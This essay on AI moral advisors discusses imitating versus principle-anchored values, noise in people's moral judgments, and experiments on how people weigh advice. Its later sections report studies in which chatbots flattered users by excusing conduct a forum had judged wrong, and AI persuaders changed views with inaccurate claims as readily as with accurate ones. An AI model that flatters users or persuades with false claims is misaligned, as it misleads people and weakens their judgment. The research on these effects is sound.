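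Berker is right that the moral premise has to come from outside the science, and in this case the philosopher can supply it herself. The science still matters, because without an experiment she might never have known that contact was affecting her judgment. The experiment required only ratings, not brain scans. But different people judged Push and Drop, so the averages don't show which individuals were inconsistent, and an advisor would have to check this for each user.

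Sunstein's critics raise a similar objection. In *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, Mikhail (2005) objects that Sunstein offers a theory of errors without a theory of what people are able to judge correctly. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) dispute one of the examples, people's aversion to betrayal by safety products. Suppose a driver chooses an air bag with a 3% risk of death in a crash over one with a 2% risk, because the second bag itself causes a small part of that 2%. Sunstein would call this a misfire because she accepted a greater risk of death. Koehler and Gershoff think that avoiding such a betrayal may be reasonable.

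Replying to critics, Sunstein (2005) maintained that we can identify moral errors without taking any contentious moral view. That is plausible for the effects of order and wording, but much less so for the air bag. If the driver knows both figures and still prefers the first bag, an advisor could call her choice an error only by assuming that nothing but the risk of death should matter to her.

### Imitated and anchored values

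Some researchers conclude that an AI system should get its standards from somewhere other than human judgment. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish systems that imitate human values from those that anchor their behavior in principles. An imitating system would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, except in familiar cases such as lying to a murderer about where his intended victim is.

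Kim and colleagues object to pure imitation because facts about what people do or believe cannot establish what anyone ought to do. Most people cheat a little, but it doesn't follow that cheating is acceptable. Adding the premise that machines ought to have our values makes the argument valid but gives a poor result, because people don't want to share all of each other's values. Popular votes have the same weakness. They note that in 1838 Pennsylvania's legislators voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

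One principle proposed as an anchor is generalization, which requires that a person's reasons for an act still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would install security and he could not get away with it. His plan therefore fails the test, whether or not anyone feels that theft is wrong.

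The principle gives a less definite answer about the donor. Suppose her reason is that this child appears in the charity's photograph and needs the money. If everyone gave for that reason, the child would soon have far more than she needed, so the plan fails. If her reason is that she wants to help a child she has come to know, the plan may pass, because different donors come to know different children. Kim and colleagues require the principle to be applied to the most general reasons that she herself thinks justify the gift. The advisor has to find out what those are, so it still faces part of the problem of reading her mind.

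Kim and colleagues favor a hybrid in which principles set the standard and observing people supplies facts. For example, forcing a car into moving traffic may be wrong where drivers don't expect it and acceptable where they do. A system would learn the local custom by observing or asking people, but the custom would matter only because a principle makes it relevant.

Unlike the own-standards test, anchoring gives an advisor grounds to correct the man who endorses his prejudice. But designers have to choose the principles, and people who reject them will get advice based on reasons they don't accept. An advisor anchored to equal concern for all lives would tell the donor to help the three children. If she believes she owes something to the child she knows, she may understand this advice and still see no reason to follow it.

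### Reflective equilibrium as a middle course

Giubilini and Savulescu hope their software would help people reach reflective equilibrium, an idea John Rawls developed. When a person's judgments and principles conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing. Her intuitions count as evidence, but she can give up any of them.

An advisor could help the donor do this by pointing out that her gift conflicts with her stated belief that all children matter equally, and by asking what she would do without the photograph. She might decide that the photograph misled her and help the three, or that her principle was too simple and people may do more for someone they have come to know. The advisor could also suggest principles she hasn't considered, including the generalization test, without requiring her to accept them.

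Both of her answers are coherent, so coherence alone doesn't determine which is right. The prejudiced man's views may also be coherent, especially if he has spent years adjusting his other beliefs to fit his prejudice. Armstrong and Mindermann mention reflective equilibrium among several methods they call "underdefined and disputed", because it doesn't specify which belief a person should give up when two conflict.

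The result may also depend on the order in which she considers the cases. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Their later study did not reproduce this difference (the figures were 59% and 62%, respectively), so the effect on principles is less certain than the effect on judgments of cases. An advisor could reduce the risk by returning to the same conflict later and presenting the cases in reverse order.

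This takes time, and an advisor need not do it for every influence. It can correct for the effect of the order of two questions and say so, since almost anyone would agree with the correction. It should first ask the parent who refuses the vaccine whether she thinks causing a death is worse than allowing one. It could ask the woman whose brother drives drunk whether, if a stranger drove drunk past her house, she would want the stranger's sister to stay silent.

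## Whether a faithful copy of human judgment would be useless

The third premise of the numbered argument assumes that a full copy of human judgment would have nothing to offer. Deciding which influences to correct matters most if that assumption is true.

A "copy" of human judgment could reproduce either a person's judgment at each moment or their usual judgment. Suppose a surgeon prefers patient A to patient B on most days but picks B when he is tired. A moment-by-moment copy would repeat that lapse, so he would learn nothing from it. A model of his usual judgment would pick A every time, so it would disagree with him when he is tired, even though nobody designed it to correct for tiredness.

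Even a moment-by-moment copy of a person's judgment is redundant only for someone who can already reach the same judgment, so it could be useful to others. Liu and colleagues mention a proposed "autonomy algorithm", which would use records of past medical decisions to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. Her family would consult it because she can't answer for herself, and they would want it to match her judgment as closely as possible.

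### How often people disagree with themselves

Suppose a woman picks patient A over patient B 80% of the time, and each choice is independent of the others. Two of her choices match if both are A (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are B (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so any two of her choices have a 68% chance of matching. A model that always picks A matches her choice 80% of the time, so it predicts her next choice better than her last choice does.

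If she picks A with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half, the model's advantage is

*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The advantage is zero if she never wavers or if she picks at random. It peaks at 12.5 percentage points, when *p* is 0.75.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how much people waver by asking the same people about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, nearly all of them choices between two plausible patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of their two studies, the researchers analyzed answers from 52 people.

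Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. Participants disagreed on the other three. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. On these harder pairs, participants gave their usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants gave consistent answers on all six pairs.

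These figures compare each answer with the person's own majority answer. Two of her answers are more likely to differ from each other than one is to differ from the majority. If the answers were independent, two answers to the same hard pair would differ roughly 17% to 20% of the time, given the averages and the spread between participants.

Participants could take back each choice before confirming it, but did so in fewer than 2% of trials with the repeated pairs, which means few of the reversals can have been accidental. Haste doesn't seem to explain them either. On the pair just described, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, while the others took 9.1. People wavered most when the weights they gave to the features made the two patients score about the same. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some of them may have been indifferent, in which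 case a model that always picks A would wrongly imply that they prefer A.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only a little more than the roughly 73% for models of different people. Part of the disagreement comes from the modeling, because models fitted to a perfectly consistent set of rules agreed only 89% of the time. Even so, developers who want a faithful copy of someone's judgment have to decide which session's judgments to copy.

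That decision is hard because some changes are improvements. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Many relied on fewer features in later sessions. An advisor should ignore that change if they were tired but follow it if they had worked out what mattered to them, and it can't tell which from their choices alone. A model of someone's usual judgment would treat both as noise, including the kind of rethinking that Keswani and colleagues saw in their interviews about kidney allocation.

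### Models that outperform the people they copy

In some tasks, a model of a person's judgment is more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, analyzed ratings of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals had already diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated the patients from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Without using the diagnoses, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced each psychologist's ratings.

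On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' ratings correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg built the models from only a seventh of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 79% of the comparisons.

A weighted sum misses any insight that can't be expressed as fixed weights, but it also leaves out the effects of boredom, fatigue and distraction. Goldberg compared the two effects with these equations:

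model's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ

judge's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and *G* measures how closely the judge's weighted sum follows the best one. *R*ₛ measures how closely the judge's ratings follow his own weighted sum, and *C* measures how well his departures from that sum match what the best weighted sum fails to predict.

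The average values were 0.68 for *G*, 0.46 for *R*ₑ, 0.77 for *R*ₛ and 0.08 for *C*. These give the model an accuracy of 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The typical psychologist's calculated accuracy is 0.29, close to the observed 0.28, with 0.24 coming from his weights and 0.05 from his departures from them. Those departures reduced his accuracy by about 0.07 and added back only 0.05.

In 1979, Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, set this result beside four others. The figures are correlations with the correct answer:

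| What people were predicting | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

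The models of the judges beat the judges every time. But random weights did about as well as those models overall, provided each feature counted in the right direction, and equal weights did better in all five cases. Most of the gain therefore came from applying sensible weights consistently rather than from capturing a particular judge's weights. People were still essential because they chose the features and knew which direction each should count in.

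Dawes knew of one published study in which people outperformed models of their own judgment. In it, 43 loan officers predicted which companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and the models 72%. Goldberg then rescaled some of the financial figures because their distributions were very uneven, and found that 72% of the models beat the officers they copied. Whether a model outperforms a person can therefore depend on how the modeler describes the cases.

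### What carries over to moral judgment

Goldberg could tell when a psychologist was wrong because he had the diagnoses. Nobody can look up which patient should have received a kidney, so the kidney studies can show only how well a model matches a person's usual judgment. If the person's departures from that judgment are noise, following the model should help. But the unusual answers in Boerstler and colleagues' study took longer, and some may have been more thoughtful. If a woman usually picks A out of habit but picks B when she thinks hard, a model of her usual judgment will recommend A even though B is her best judgment.

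The success of equal weights in prediction doesn't carry over easily to moral advice either. Equal weights are a convenient approximation for predicting grades, but a moral advisor needs the right weights because they reflect what people value. In allocating kidneys, for example, counting past drinking as heavily as years of life gained is a moral position that many people would reject.

Equal weights once helped settle a public dispute with a moral side. In 1974, the Denver police wanted new bullets that were more likely to stop someone from shooting back, and opponents objected that these would cause worse injuries. According to Dawes, two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on how well they would stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each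 aim should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that did better than the old one on all three, and the city council accepted it. A surgeon who has one kidney for two patients can't find a similar solution, because no option is better for both.

A model also keeps the judge's biases, and it can make their effects worse. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a kidney, but 60% of the time the surgeon picks the one who resembles him. A model that reports his usual choice will pick that patient every time, so the other patient's chance falls from 40% to zero. Removing noise without removing bias can therefore make treatment more unequal.

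### A second opinion from a copy

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the surgeon can be more confident in choosing patient A if his program also predicts A. How much more confident he should be depends on whether he and the program tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each picks the better patient 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If the program makes all the same mistakes he does, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time, so its agreement gives him no reason to be more confident.

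The same point applies when they score patients instead of choosing between them. Let *v* be the error variance of each score, or the average squared error if errors average zero, and let *r* be the correlation between the surgeon's errors and the program's. The average of their two scores has an error variance of

(*v* + *v* + 2*rv*) / 4 = *v*(1 + *r*) / 2

The average has half the error variance of one score when *r* = 0, and three-quarters when *r* = 0.5. When *r* = 1, it has the full variance *v*, so adding a second opinion from a perfect copy does not reduce the error variance.

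Adding more advisors of the same kind doesn't help much. If each score has error variance *v* and the errors of any two scores have correlation *r*, the average of *n* scores has error variance *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*. With *r* = 0.5, averaging the scores of a hundred advisors still leaves slightly more than half the error variance of a single score, so asking many copies of one chatbot is a poor substitute for asking people who make different mistakes.

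Goldberg found that pooling different people's judgments worked better than modeling one person. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model of a single psychologist. A model of the average rating reached only 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

An advisor that differs from the surgeon does not always improve his judgment. If its errors are independent of the surgeon's but have four times the variance, the average of their scores has an error variance of (*v* + 4*v*) / 4, or 1.25*v*, so the surgeon would do better alone. The formula also assumes that both are estimating the same thing. If the surgeon wants to save the most years of life and the advisor favors whoever has waited longest, averaging their scores does not bring the surgeon closer to what he would judge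 on reflection.

A model of a surgeon's usual judgment can warn him about a lapse but not about a prejudice he always has. To catch the prejudice, he needs an advisor that doesn't share it. He should also form his own view before he looks at the advice, because otherwise he may start to make the same errors as the advisor.

### Whether people who can recognize good advice need it

Liu and colleagues worry that moral advice may be redundant, because anyone able to recognize good advice has little need of it. They trace this worry to the problem of the criterion, which the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus raised about knowledge in general. They also draw on Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest, he chooses one whose views he knows, so he has partly chosen his answer before he asks.

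But checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly say which two numbers between 80 and 100 multiply to 8,633, but most people can check that 89 × 97 works. Moral reasons can also be easier to recognize than to think of. Suppose a father plans to divide his estate equally among his three children, and an advisor points out that one daughter gave up her job for four years to look after him. He may see at once that this matters, even though he hadn't thought of it and has no general theory of fair inheritance.

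Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, make a distinction that supports this reply. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, in which case she has to trust him, or he can point to the window and let her see for herself. A remark can even help when the speaker knows nothing about the matter. In another example, Rahij jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her paper, and she thinks back and realizes that she has. She didn't need to know whether Rahij was a reliable judge of statistics, because she could check her own work.

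The problem of the criterion is more serious when a person has to accept a verdict on trust, but some of it remains even when the advisor gives reasons. The father can check what the advisor says about his daughter, but he can't check for a reason the advisor left out, such as a forgotten loan from his son. He may also agree that his daughter's sacrifice counts without knowing how much more she should inherit because of it.

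### Questions instead of verdicts

The philosophers Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic assistant, which questions people instead of telling them what to do. It would ask the father what each of his children has done for him, then let him decide how to divide the estate. Landes and colleagues favor this design, and Liu and colleagues think it may suit people who want to become better at moral judgment. Because the assistant gives no verdict, it can't be redundant by repeating one the father has already reached. Even a rough copy of his own judgment might help him this way, since people often notice a flaw in a plan when they have to explain it. But a perfect copy would overlook the daughter's sacrifice, as he did, so it wouldn't ask about it.

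Phrasing advice as a question doesn't guarantee that people will think for themselves. Landes and colleagues point out that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can be an instruction. A blunt claim that steak is right because it gives the most pleasure can make a diner think, if she treats it as something to examine. People also have to believe that the advisor's questions deserve an answer. A researcher may laugh when a colleague jokingly asks, as usual, about her statistics, but she has good reason to check her work when a colleague with statistical training asks the same thing. Designers therefore have to make an assistant credible enough for people to consider its questions but not so authoritative that they obey it.

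One reason to accept this difficulty is the risk of moral deskilling, in which people lose moral skill because they stop using it. Drivers who rely on GPS, for comparison, lose some of their ability to find their way. Landes and colleagues don't think this loss matters much if the drivers learn something more useful instead, because reading a map is only a means to an end. But they think moral skill is valuable in itself, so gaining other skills would not make up for losing it. The GPS comparison makes it plausible that moral skill fades in the same way, but doesn't establish it.

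An advisor that closely resembles its user may increase this risk. People tend to think their own values are better than other people's, and Landes and colleagues expect them to give authority to an advisor that uses those values. A close copy would also rarely surprise them, so they would have few occasions to question it. If the surgeon followed his program for a year, his choices would no longer be independent evidence of what he thinks. A new version trained on those choices would learn partly from the old version's advice.

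But answering questions takes time, and the surgeon who gets a call at 3 a.m. may have only a few minutes. He could use a Socratic assistant during the day to work out how much waiting time or past drinking should count, and save the answers for a program that makes predictions at night. That would give him practice in moral judgment and a quick second opinion when he needs one.

### Complementing human judgment

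Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, question whether AI should copy human intelligence at all. "Humans are not in short supply", they write, and a machine with a human-like psychology might suffer. They would rather build machines that work with people as colleagues and make up for human weaknesses, including those in moral thinking. A good colleague would know when to ask for help and understand what people do well and badly.

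Such a machine might show the surgeon a fact in a patient's chart that he had no time to read, warn him that he usually decides similar cases differently, or raise an objection that a colleague with other values would make. Only the warning requires a model of the surgeon's own judgment.

Dietrich and colleagues are right that there are plenty of humans, but few of them are rested, well informed and available to a surgeon at 3 a.m. A faithful copy of a good colleague could be very useful then, even if it only gave the advice that the colleague would give in the morning.

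## Whether people follow moral advice that differs from their own judgment

Advice that differs from the surgeon's own judgment helps him only if he listens to it. According to the first premise of the numbered argument, advice loses its relevance when it differs too much from human judgment. Railton similarly thought that a person's good must be able to engage him. Psychologists have a standard way to study whether people ignore such advice.

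### How distance changes the weight of advice

Participants answer a question, see someone else's answer, and then answer again. The weight they give to the advice is the shift in their judgment divided by the distance to the advice:

weight = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose the woman whose brother drives drunk rates her duty to report him at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Her advisor rates it at 80, and she moves to 66. She has moved 6 of the 20 points between her rating and the advisor's, so she has given the advice a weight of 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

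Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students for the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and paid them for accuracy. In his first study, 30 students gave other students' estimates an average weight of 0.27, although those estimates were about as accurate as their own. Yaniv attributes this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's.

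To vary the distance, he gave 76 students advice that a computer had made by adding years to their first answers or subtracting them. He also divided the students by how accurate those first answers were. Multiplying the average weights by the average distances gives a rough idea of how far the advice moved them:

| Distance of the advice | Weight, better-informed students | Approximate shift | Weight, less-informed students | Approximate shift |
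|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 years | 0.31 | 5 years | 0.38 | 7 years |
| 43 years | 0.28 | 12 years | 0.34 | 15 years |
| 72 years | 0.23 | 17 years | 0.30 | 22 years |

Students gave less weight to advice that was further from their own judgment, but the weight fell much more slowly than the distance grew. Advice that was four times as far away moved them about three times as far.

The pattern was less regular when Yaniv used real estimates from other people. Better-informed students gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice a weight of 0.17, but the weight did not clearly decline with distance among the other students. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* concludes that the use of advice is "a more complex function of advice distance than previously assumed".

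These experiments concern facts, so they don't directly test any of the three senses of relevance. If someone's date for the Suez Canal is 70 years from yours, at least one of you is wrong, and you might earn money by moving your estimate toward theirs. But someone whose view of your duty to your brother is far from yours may care about different things. People could therefore give less weight to moral advice far from their own view than to dates far from their own estimate.

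### Trust in advisors who disagree

Trust in an advisor is easier to study than the weight people give to advice because it requires only one rating. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in total. In the first, 1,008 people judged dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find a group hiding in a cellar. They then read advice from a human expert or an AI system and rated how trustworthy the advisor was. Some advisors gave the utilitarian answer, that killing one person would have better consequences overall. Others said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

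Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, even when both gave the same advice. But agreement with the advice seems to have mattered more. In the first two studies, the coefficient linking agreement to trust was between 0.48 and 0.63, while the coefficient for having a human advisor instead of an AI was between 0.14 and 0.32. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because agreement had seven levels and advisor type had only two.

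The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about whom to help. In one, an engineer has planned to spend a week building houses for a charity, but her mother is housebound and lonely after an operation. About two-thirds of participants rejected the utilitarian answer in these dilemmas, and participants had less trust in advisors who gave it. That difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, so much of the distrust of utilitarian advice about helping came from disagreement with it. For dilemmas about killing, a small difference remained (coefficient 0.11).

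The University of Kent's research summary, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, reports that people distrust AI advisors particularly when the advice is utilitarian. But in the detailed results for the second study's dilemmas about killing, utilitarian advice reduced trust in human advisors more than in AI advisors, after accounting for agreement with the advice. Participants were also less surprised when the utilitarian advice came from an AI.

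Participants who agreed with a human's advice expected to agree with that person again, but they were less inclined to expect this of an AI. They seem to have attributed their agreement with the AI partly to luck. If so, an AI advisor can't earn lasting trust just by matching someone's verdict once.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports that Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated a language model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. This is compatible with Myers and Everett's result. Myers and Everett gave human and AI advisors the same words, which isolates the effect of the label, whereas Dillion and colleagues compared different pieces of advice. People may prefer a model's advice and still trust the model less because it is a machine.

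In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) asked 30 people and two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to judge 60 scenarios and justify their answers. Another 230 people read a selection of the answers, guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed. These readers agreed more with the models than with people in dilemmas where someone harms another person directly, such as by pushing him off a bridge. But they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, even when the researchers had disguised the models' answers by shortening them and adding typos.

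This doesn't show that suspicion caused the disagreement, because someone who dislikes an answer may conclude that a machine wrote it. Myers and Everett avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random. Garcia and colleagues measured something closer to the second sense of relevance, because they asked people whether they accepted the justification as well as the verdict. But a reader can accept a justification as reasonable without regarding it as a reason for her to act.

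### Following advice without trusting the advisor

Distrust would matter less if people followed the advice anyway. Krügel and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that they do, in an experiment that Myers and Everett describe. Participants read ChatGPT's advice about sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both sides, and participants found the sacrifice more acceptable when the advice they read endorsed it, whether the researchers attributed that advice to ChatGPT or to a human. But the advice was fixed text about a choice that hardly anyone faces.

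Landes and colleagues studied advice on everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns that he could get $300 online. In their first study, 189 people read advice from the language model GPT-4o, which the researchers labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or a philosopher. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read unselfish advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the label made no significant difference to their answers.

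The next study recorded 490 people's judgments about a moral dilemma before and after they used a chatbot called AdviceAI. For some participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to give useless advice in the practice rounds. For example, it told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. People rated this version far lower than the helpful one, but its later advice about the dilemma changed their judgments about as much as the helpful version's did.

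Selfish advice changed people's answers by 22 points on average, and unselfish advice by 15. In a third study, which used the same kind of dilemmas, participants began well toward the unselfish end of the scale. If participants here did too, the selfish advice was further from their own judgment and still moved them more. But they would also have had less room to move toward the unselfish end, so this is weak evidence about how distance affects people's response to advice.

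The third study allows a rough estimate of the weight people gave to the advice. On a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (unselfish), participants who received ordinary selfish advice moved from 25.3 to 16.9 on average. If we place the advice at −50, its weight was

(16.9 − 25.3) / (−50 − 25.3) = 0.11

This weight is about half the lowest in the table of Yaniv's results. AdviceAI recommended an action and gave no number, so placing its advice at the end of the scale may exaggerate its distance from people's own judgments and make the weight look too small. Still, people seem to have discounted the advice heavily without dismissing it.

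### Whether reasons make a difference

If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, as Yaniv suggests, giving reasons should make them weigh it more heavily. In their third study, Landes and colleagues tested this on 663 people, all of whom received selfish advice. One group got plausible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second got only a recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma. A third got absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for too little.

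Participants moved about 7 points toward the selfish option when they got no reasons. The plausible reasons didn't persuade them significantly more, and the absurd reasons backfired, moving them about 7 points toward keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it seems good enough and nothing about it looks obviously wrong. Krügel and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that adding a short justification to ChatGPT's advice about a sacrificial dilemma made it no more persuasive.

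The study gives some support to the first sense of relevance. Few people could see a laptop's feelings as a reason to break a promise, and advice that relied on those feelings lost its influence. Advice from Rini's machines, which protect sofas as if they were babies, would presumably be no more persuasive.

The result for plausible reasons is harder to interpret. The averages imply that people who received them moved about 10 points, compared with 7 for people who received none, so the study may have missed a small effect. These were also reasons for breaking a promise to a relative for $100, and participants in the first study had rated selfish advice only 39 out of 100 for quality, compared with 79 for unselfish advice. Reasons that people found stronger might have had more effect. The experiment shows that people can change a moral judgment without being given reasons, but not that reasons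 never matter.

### Changing opponents' minds

An AI system used to persuade people can change their views much more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text, and then rated their agreement again.

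Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, debaters increased agreement by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and AI increased it by about 13. People who had opposed the proposal could still be persuaded. After talking to AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests that advice far from a person's own view can have a large effect if it comes with enough supporting information. That is in some tension with the finding that plausible reasons added little to the effect of AdviceAI's recommendation, though AdviceAI gave only four sentences, while Hackenburg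 and colleagues' conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants who replied. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

The fourth experiment tested the third sense of relevance, whether people would act. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Giving away part of a small bonus is also much easier than reporting a brother to the police.

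Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI which position to promote, whereas a moral advisor should help people decide for themselves. Their results show that AI can change people's opinions. They also give a reason for caution, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

### Chatbots that side with the user

Commercial chatbots may have the opposite fault of agreeing too much with their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models said, on average, that the user was not at fault in 51% of cases. They also endorsed the user's conduct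 in 47% of their clear responses to statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone.

The Reddit test included only people the forum had blamed, so a model that disagreed with the forum could only err in the user's favor. The test doesn't show how often the same models blame people the forum would excuse. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

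In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot treated the user's actions as justified, and the other treated them as unjustified. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had used the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize, make amends or change their own behavior. The effects were larger in a separate experiment in which 804 people read about someone else's conflict and imagined being that person.

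One possible explanation is that the agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person less often and said less about their perspective. But both versions had a fixed opinion before the conversation began, and there was no neutral chatbot for comparison. We therefore can't tell whether the agreeable version made people less willing to repair the relationship, the critical version made them more willing, or both. The study also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized.

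People preferred the agreeable version. In both experiments they rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to use it again. They also trusted it more. Users of the agreeable and critical versions were equally likely to describe theirs as objective or fair.

This is a problem with judging a moral advisor by how relevant it seems to its users. The agreeable chatbot stayed close to users' own judgment and earned their trust, but it may have done so by repeating their tendency to see a conflict only from their own side, which many of them would reject. Developers who train models on users' ratings could make the problem worse by rewarding this tendency.

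However, disagreement only modestly reduced people's stated willingness to return to a chatbot, even when the chatbot treated their conduct as morally unacceptable. An advisor that asked how the other person might feel would probably reduce it less, although what people do over months could differ from what they say after one conversation.

### When advice deserves to be followed

None of these measures shows whether the advice was good. People can follow bad advice because it sounds confident, or reject good advice because they don't like it. If an advisor works from people's own standards, its advice deserves to be followed if it brings them closer to what they would judge without their errors. On the ideal observer view, advice deserves to be followed only if it matches what the ideal judge would advise, even if the person would never accept it.

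The greatest danger for an advisor that corrects people may be selective acceptance, in which they take the advice that agrees with them and dismiss the rest. Suppose a woman faces a series of choices between two options, and picks the one she would endorse on reflection 70% of the time. Her advisor does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The value of the advice depends on what she does when they disagree:

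| What she does when the advisor disagrees | How often she ends up right |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 70% |
| Follows the advice half the time, at random | 75% |
| Always follows the advice | 80% |
| Always recognizes which of them is right | 94% |

A person who accepts only the advice she already agrees with makes as many mistakes as before and is more confident about them. Always following the advisor is better, but she then depends on it and repeats all its errors. She gains most by working out who is right each time they disagree.

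The experiments suggest that people can reject absurd advice but are much less able to judge advice that merely sounds sensible. Landes and colleagues' participants rejected absurd reasons, but a recommendation without reasons swayed them about as much as one with plausible reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could rarely spot false claims.

An advisor could help by explaining what would have to be true for its advice to be wrong. It could also ask the user a month later whether she still agrees with the advice. If she apologized to a friend on its advice and still thinks she was right to, that is better evidence that the advice was good than the rating she gave at the end of the conversation.

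## How closely current language models match human moral judgment

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments to predict what people think of everyday acts. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as fine, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples outside its training data, it matched people's judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3, which had no special moral training.

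Delphi received more than four million queries from the public, and its answers showed prejudice and inconsistency as well as good sense. Jiang and colleagues, whose team included Rini, did not think matching public opinion was enough. They cited Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which requires "work from both ends", from people's opinions and from principles. Delphi was an attempt to work from people's opinions, so it learned what they think, including much that they might disown on reflection.

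### What a high score can hide

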